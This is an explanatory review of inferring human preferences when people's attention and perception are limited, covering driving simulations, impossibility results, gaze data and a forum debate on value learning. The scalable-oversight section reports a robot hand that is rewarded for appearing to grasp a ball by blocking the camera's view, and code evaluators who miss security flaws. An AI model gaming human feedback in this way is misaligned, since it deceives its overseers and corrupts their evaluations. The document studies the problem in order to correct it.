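$$P_\lambda(C\mid s)\propto e^{\text{VOR}(s,C)+H_\lambda(s,C)}$$

To see how the weights work, suppose that the driver has settled on every object except one ice patch. Ignoring a harmless patch costs the driver five points on average, while ignoring a dangerous one costs 30. These are the chances that the driver attends to it:

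| Ice patch | No bias | Moderate bias ($\lambda=-10$) | Strong bias ($\lambda=-100$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 98% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Dangerous | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Banerjee and colleagues' illustration shows this pattern. A driver with a moderate bias drives over one ice patch but avoids a riskier one, while a driver with a strong bias drives over both and risks hitting parked cars.

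To infer the weights, the algorithm looks for those that make the recorded driving most likely. The driver's construal is unknown, so the likelihood adds up all the possibilities:

$$P(\text{driving}\mid\lambda)=\sum_C P_\lambda(C\mid s_1)\prod_t\pi_C(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Each term is the probability that the driver chose a construal, multiplied by the probability of the recorded actions given that construal. Suppose a driver crosses the harmless patch, and the probability of crossing is 90% if the driver ignored the ice and 1% otherwise. The likelihood is 0.026 with no bias and 0.90 with the moderate bias, so this one crossing raises the odds of the moderate bias over no bias by a factor of about 35.

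#### What reward inference could not reproduce

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might still have found a reward that explained such driving, such as one for driving on ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this in DrivingWorld, a simple driving game on a grid. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the game, and hitting a cone loses 10. On ice, the car has a 40% chance of slipping sideways.

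A simulated driver with a moderate bias to ignore ice and a bias to notice cones generated 100 drives. The reward-learning algorithm received the true rewards and could add bonuses for driving on ice. It could also adjust the driver's randomness and how much the driver valued the future.

The original driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, but even the best-fitting driver mostly visited the first and largely avoided the second. It also drove more erratically than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

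So a preference can't always account for behaviour caused by a mistake in attention. But the algorithm could add bonuses only for certain kinds of ice patch, so a more flexible reward might have fitted the driving better. The comparison also favoured the attention-aware method, because the same kind of model had generated the driving.

#### Recovering the biases

In a larger test, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars. The method recovered the weights for ice and cones well from 125 drives per driver, but was less accurate for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that most simulated drivers attended to parked cars whatever their bias, so that bias had little effect on their driving.

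They then used a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, chosen because the vehicles had to respond to each other, such as when merging onto a highway. An existing driving program controlled one car, and the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from it. In a highway scene, the program drove almost normally when it could see only the car it had to pass. When it could see only a car behind, it drove straight for its destination and crashed.

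The biases in this test concerned how the other vehicles were moving, including whether they were heading towards the driver. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers, using 80 nine-second drives (12 minutes) from each.

All the behaviour in these tests was synthetic. The Waymo recordings supplied the traffic, but a program did the driving, and it chose what to attend to exactly as the method assumes. The researchers also gave the method the true reward, so it had to infer only the biases. The results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but real drivers may not fit them.

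Some of the assumptions would also fit Freeway poorly. The driver chooses one construal at the start and keeps it, whereas a Freeway player may first notice a car when halfway across the road. More seriously, the score for each construal uses the real consequences of ignoring an object, so a driver without a strong bias nearly always notices whatever is most dangerous. But a car far from a player's gaze is blurred and crowded however dangerous it is. A researcher could add a weight for distance from the gaze, but it would have to be strong enough to outweigh the danger.

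### Can limits and preferences be separated?

When the reward is unknown too, the same behaviour can have several explanations. The Freeway player who failed to dodge 41% of the dangerous cars could be any of these people:

| Cars the player missed | Failures to dodge cars the player saw | Overall failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 41% |
| 50% | 32% | 41% |
| None | 41% | 41% |

A player who sees poorly but cares a lot about avoiding collisions can collide just as often as one who sees everything but cares only slightly. When that happens, an observer can't tell them apart by counting collisions, however long they play.

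Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general version of this. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including what the person notices and how they reason. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour regardless of the reward. They assume the algorithm is already given exactly what the person would do in every state, so further observation cannot help.

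A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work either, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The player wants nothing and just happens to press these keys.
- The player wants to press exactly these keys, and does.
- The player wants the opposite of what we think, and always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

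The last of these explanations is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs. Favouring simpler explanations would therefore do little to distinguish a player who hates collisions from one who loves them but is as bad as possible at having them. Acting on the wrong explanation could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

They offer only qualitative arguments that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, and they call this a conjecture. The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on that conjecture. They conclude that the algorithm needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, which it cannot get from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share such assumptions.

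#### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make only weak assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. One version first learned from tasks with known rewards. The other began with a network that planned optimally and adjusted it to fit the demonstrator.

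The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid. Some planned well, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by small rewards. Half of them also acted partly at random. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a good planner would earn, on average, by pursuing the inferred reward. The two group averages are calculated from the published results for each demonstrator.

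| Method | Demonstrators without randomness | Demonstrators with randomness | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that started out optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming optimal planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

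Learning how the demonstrator planned beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues say that errors in the network's planning "dwarfed" this benefit, because an exact calculation did much better when the demonstrator was optimal. Their conclusion holds for demonstrators who didn't act at random, but the exact calculation did much worse than learning for those who did. The better choice therefore depends on how wrong the fixed assumption is.

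The experiment also supports Steinhardt and Evans's warning about prediction. Shah and colleagues also learned the planner and the reward together from scratch, without the optimal starting point. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72% of the actions in new grids, compared with 62% for the network that learned from known rewards. But acting on the reward it inferred earned only 3% of the maximum, so it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

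Vision experiments can apply a version of the known-reward approach to perceptual limits. When researchers ask volunteers which way a small disc is facing, they can reasonably assume that the volunteers want to answer correctly, and so attribute most errors to eyesight. They can then apply that measurement to the game. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still requires an assumption about what people want, but this one is much safer than an assumption about whether a Freeway player minds collisions. But Shah and colleagues' method also assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and a vision test is not very similar to a fast game.

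#### Letting the same person meet different situations

Rane, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, jointly infer a person's reward and what the person noticed. In their main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through an unlocked building. If Alice doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she prefers it.

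One test used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had lighter squares, called notches, that people could walk through. A simulated walker who preferred pink but didn't know about the notches reached the pink goal in only one of three mazes, the one with an open path to it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred with confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The algorithm that accounted for both the reward and the walker's knowledge correctly inferred a preference for pink.

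The maze with the open path made this possible, because it showed the walker's preference when the notches didn't matter. The choice was also much narrower than in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which allows any planner. The equivalent in Freeway would be cars that cross where the player is looking. If the player reliably dodges those, the collisions with distant cars are probably oversights.

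Rane and colleagues also asked 100 people to watch the same routes and judge what the walker preferred and whether the walker knew about the notches. The participants' answers were much closer to those of the algorithm that considered both. This is some evidence that people share assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### What gaze adds

Gaze data helps to distinguish a collision the player accepted from one the player never saw coming. Formally, the algorithm replaces the true state with a sum over what the player might have perceived, $h$, given the screen $x$ and the gaze $g$:

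$$P(a\mid x,g,R)=\sum_h P(a\mid h,R)\,P(h\mid x,g)$$

In the example with 100 cars, an algorithm given the fact that the player did not see 80% of them, but not which ones, put the probability that the player minded collisions at 84%. If gaze data identified the 20 cars the player saw, 19 of which the player dodged, that probability would rise above 99.99%. The algorithm could ignore the 80 unseen cars, because they would provide no evidence about whether the player minded collisions.

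Real gaze data would not show for certain which cars the player saw. The player may have followed a car from the corner of the eye, or looked straight at it while thinking about something else. But the algorithm needs only a reasonable estimate of the probability that the player saw each car. If the player was 95% likely to have seen a car, a single failure to dodge it raises the chance that the player doesn't mind collisions from 50% to 87%. If the player was 5% likely to have seen it, the chance rises only to 51%.

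Where people look also depends on what they want. A player who doesn't mind collisions has less reason to check for cars, so looking away is weak evidence of not caring. An algorithm that assumed players always missed cars by accident would ignore this evidence.

A limit can therefore reveal preferences as well as hide them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example involving optimism bias. An agent stands near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes above and below. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, a player who could see the whole screen clearly would not need to look anywhere in particular. Human players see sharply in only a small area, so they have to choose where to look, and their choices show what they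 think is important.

Existing work on inferring preferences makes little use of what players failed to see. The coverage-based gaze loss improved reward learning on the Atari-HEAD games by directing the network to the places players looked, but it did not account for what they missed. Banerjee and colleagues infer attention from driving behaviour alone. The Atari-HEAD recordings contain the data needed to combine these approaches, including the true score for checking the inferred reward. However, the players could pause the game, so they probably missed fewer cars than people usually do.

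### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The same problem arises when people judge a machine's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes people approved because the hand seemed to be holding the ball, when it was only between the ball and the camera. Taken at face value, their feedback rewarded the robot for placing its hand there.

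Lang and Forré propose to credit the feedback to what the person believed had happened. They describe each piece of behaviour by a list of features. If $t_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ was really present, $b_i$ how strongly the person believed it was, and $r_i$ how much the person values it, then

$$\text{feedback}=\sum_i b_i r_i \qquad\qquad \text{true value}=\sum_i t_i r_i$$

An algorithm that knows the beliefs can solve the first equation for the values and use them in the second.

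A feature's value can't be inferred from a person's feedback if the person never notices the feature. In one of the paper's examples, someone evaluates computer code without noticing a security flaw. The flaw's value is then multiplied by zero in every piece of feedback, so the feedback is consistent with any value, and the algorithm might conclude that flaws are good.

One additional example can solve the problem. Suppose the person gives 3 points to code with the undetected flaw. They then give −2 to code that they think is identical except that it has the same flaw, which they notice this time. The flaw must be worth −5, so the algorithm can infer that the person would also give the first piece of code −2 if they noticed its flaw. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true values when the person's beliefs about the examples cover all the combinations of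 features that can occur.

The work is theoretical, and this result requires the algorithm to have an accurate account of the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest that a large AI model could supply an approximate account, which would suffice if it were flexible enough to represent the true one. For a game player, gaze data and measurements of human vision would be a more direct source of information about those beliefs.

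### Whether learning preferences is the hard part

Steinhardt and Evans discuss inverse reinforcement learning because some researchers, most notably Stuart Russell, have proposed it as a way for advanced AI to learn human values. Others doubt that learning these values will be the main difficulty.

Beth Barnes is one of the doubters. In September 2022 she advertised jobs on a project to test AI models for dangerous abilities. In the comments, a forum user called P. asked for a standard test of value learning based on video games. Inexperienced people would play for a score, and an algorithm would receive their screens and key presses but not the score. The algorithm would then play in their place and try to earn as many points as possible. Barnes thought this was a reasonable benchmark but was unlikely to prioritise it, and she did not expect advanced AI to have a problem learning human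 values.

P. replied that it depends on what "learning values" means. An AI might have information about human values in its general knowledge of the world but be unable to isolate them well enough to pursue them at a superhuman level. P. did not expect AIs to gain that ability by default. P. also argued that games have an advantage over most written tasks, because the score shows when an algorithm has learned a poor substitute for what the player wanted.

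Lawrence Chan, another participant, pointed out that Atari-HEAD and the CrowdPlay recordings already make such tests possible. Chan suggested that researchers had largely lost interest in learning values from demonstrations and moved on to language models and to asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. P. answered that most existing tests use demonstrations from programs instead of people and don't follow a common standard.

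P. also proposed a harder test in which the algorithm plays alongside an imitation of a person and has to help it score. The two would receive different inputs, just as people have different perspectives. This test would come much closer to showing whether an algorithm can allow for perceptual limits, provided the imitation shared those limits.

The exchange belongs to a longer dispute over which part of the problem is hard. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* responds to the view that getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal was always 99% of the difficulty, and choosing the right goal only 1%. It points out that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2016 talk, had also treated identifying human values as a major problem.

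The Freeway calculation gives Barnes's side some support. It began with even odds, but an AI with general knowledge would already expect players to avoid cars. Suppose the AI starts out 99% sure that the player minds collisions. If it wrongly assumes that the player sees every car, one failure to dodge raises the chance that the player doesn't mind to only 9%, but three in a row raise it to 91%. If it allows for missed cars, the chance after three failures is 2%. General knowledge also helps less with preferences that vary between people, such as how much risk a player will accept for a few more points.
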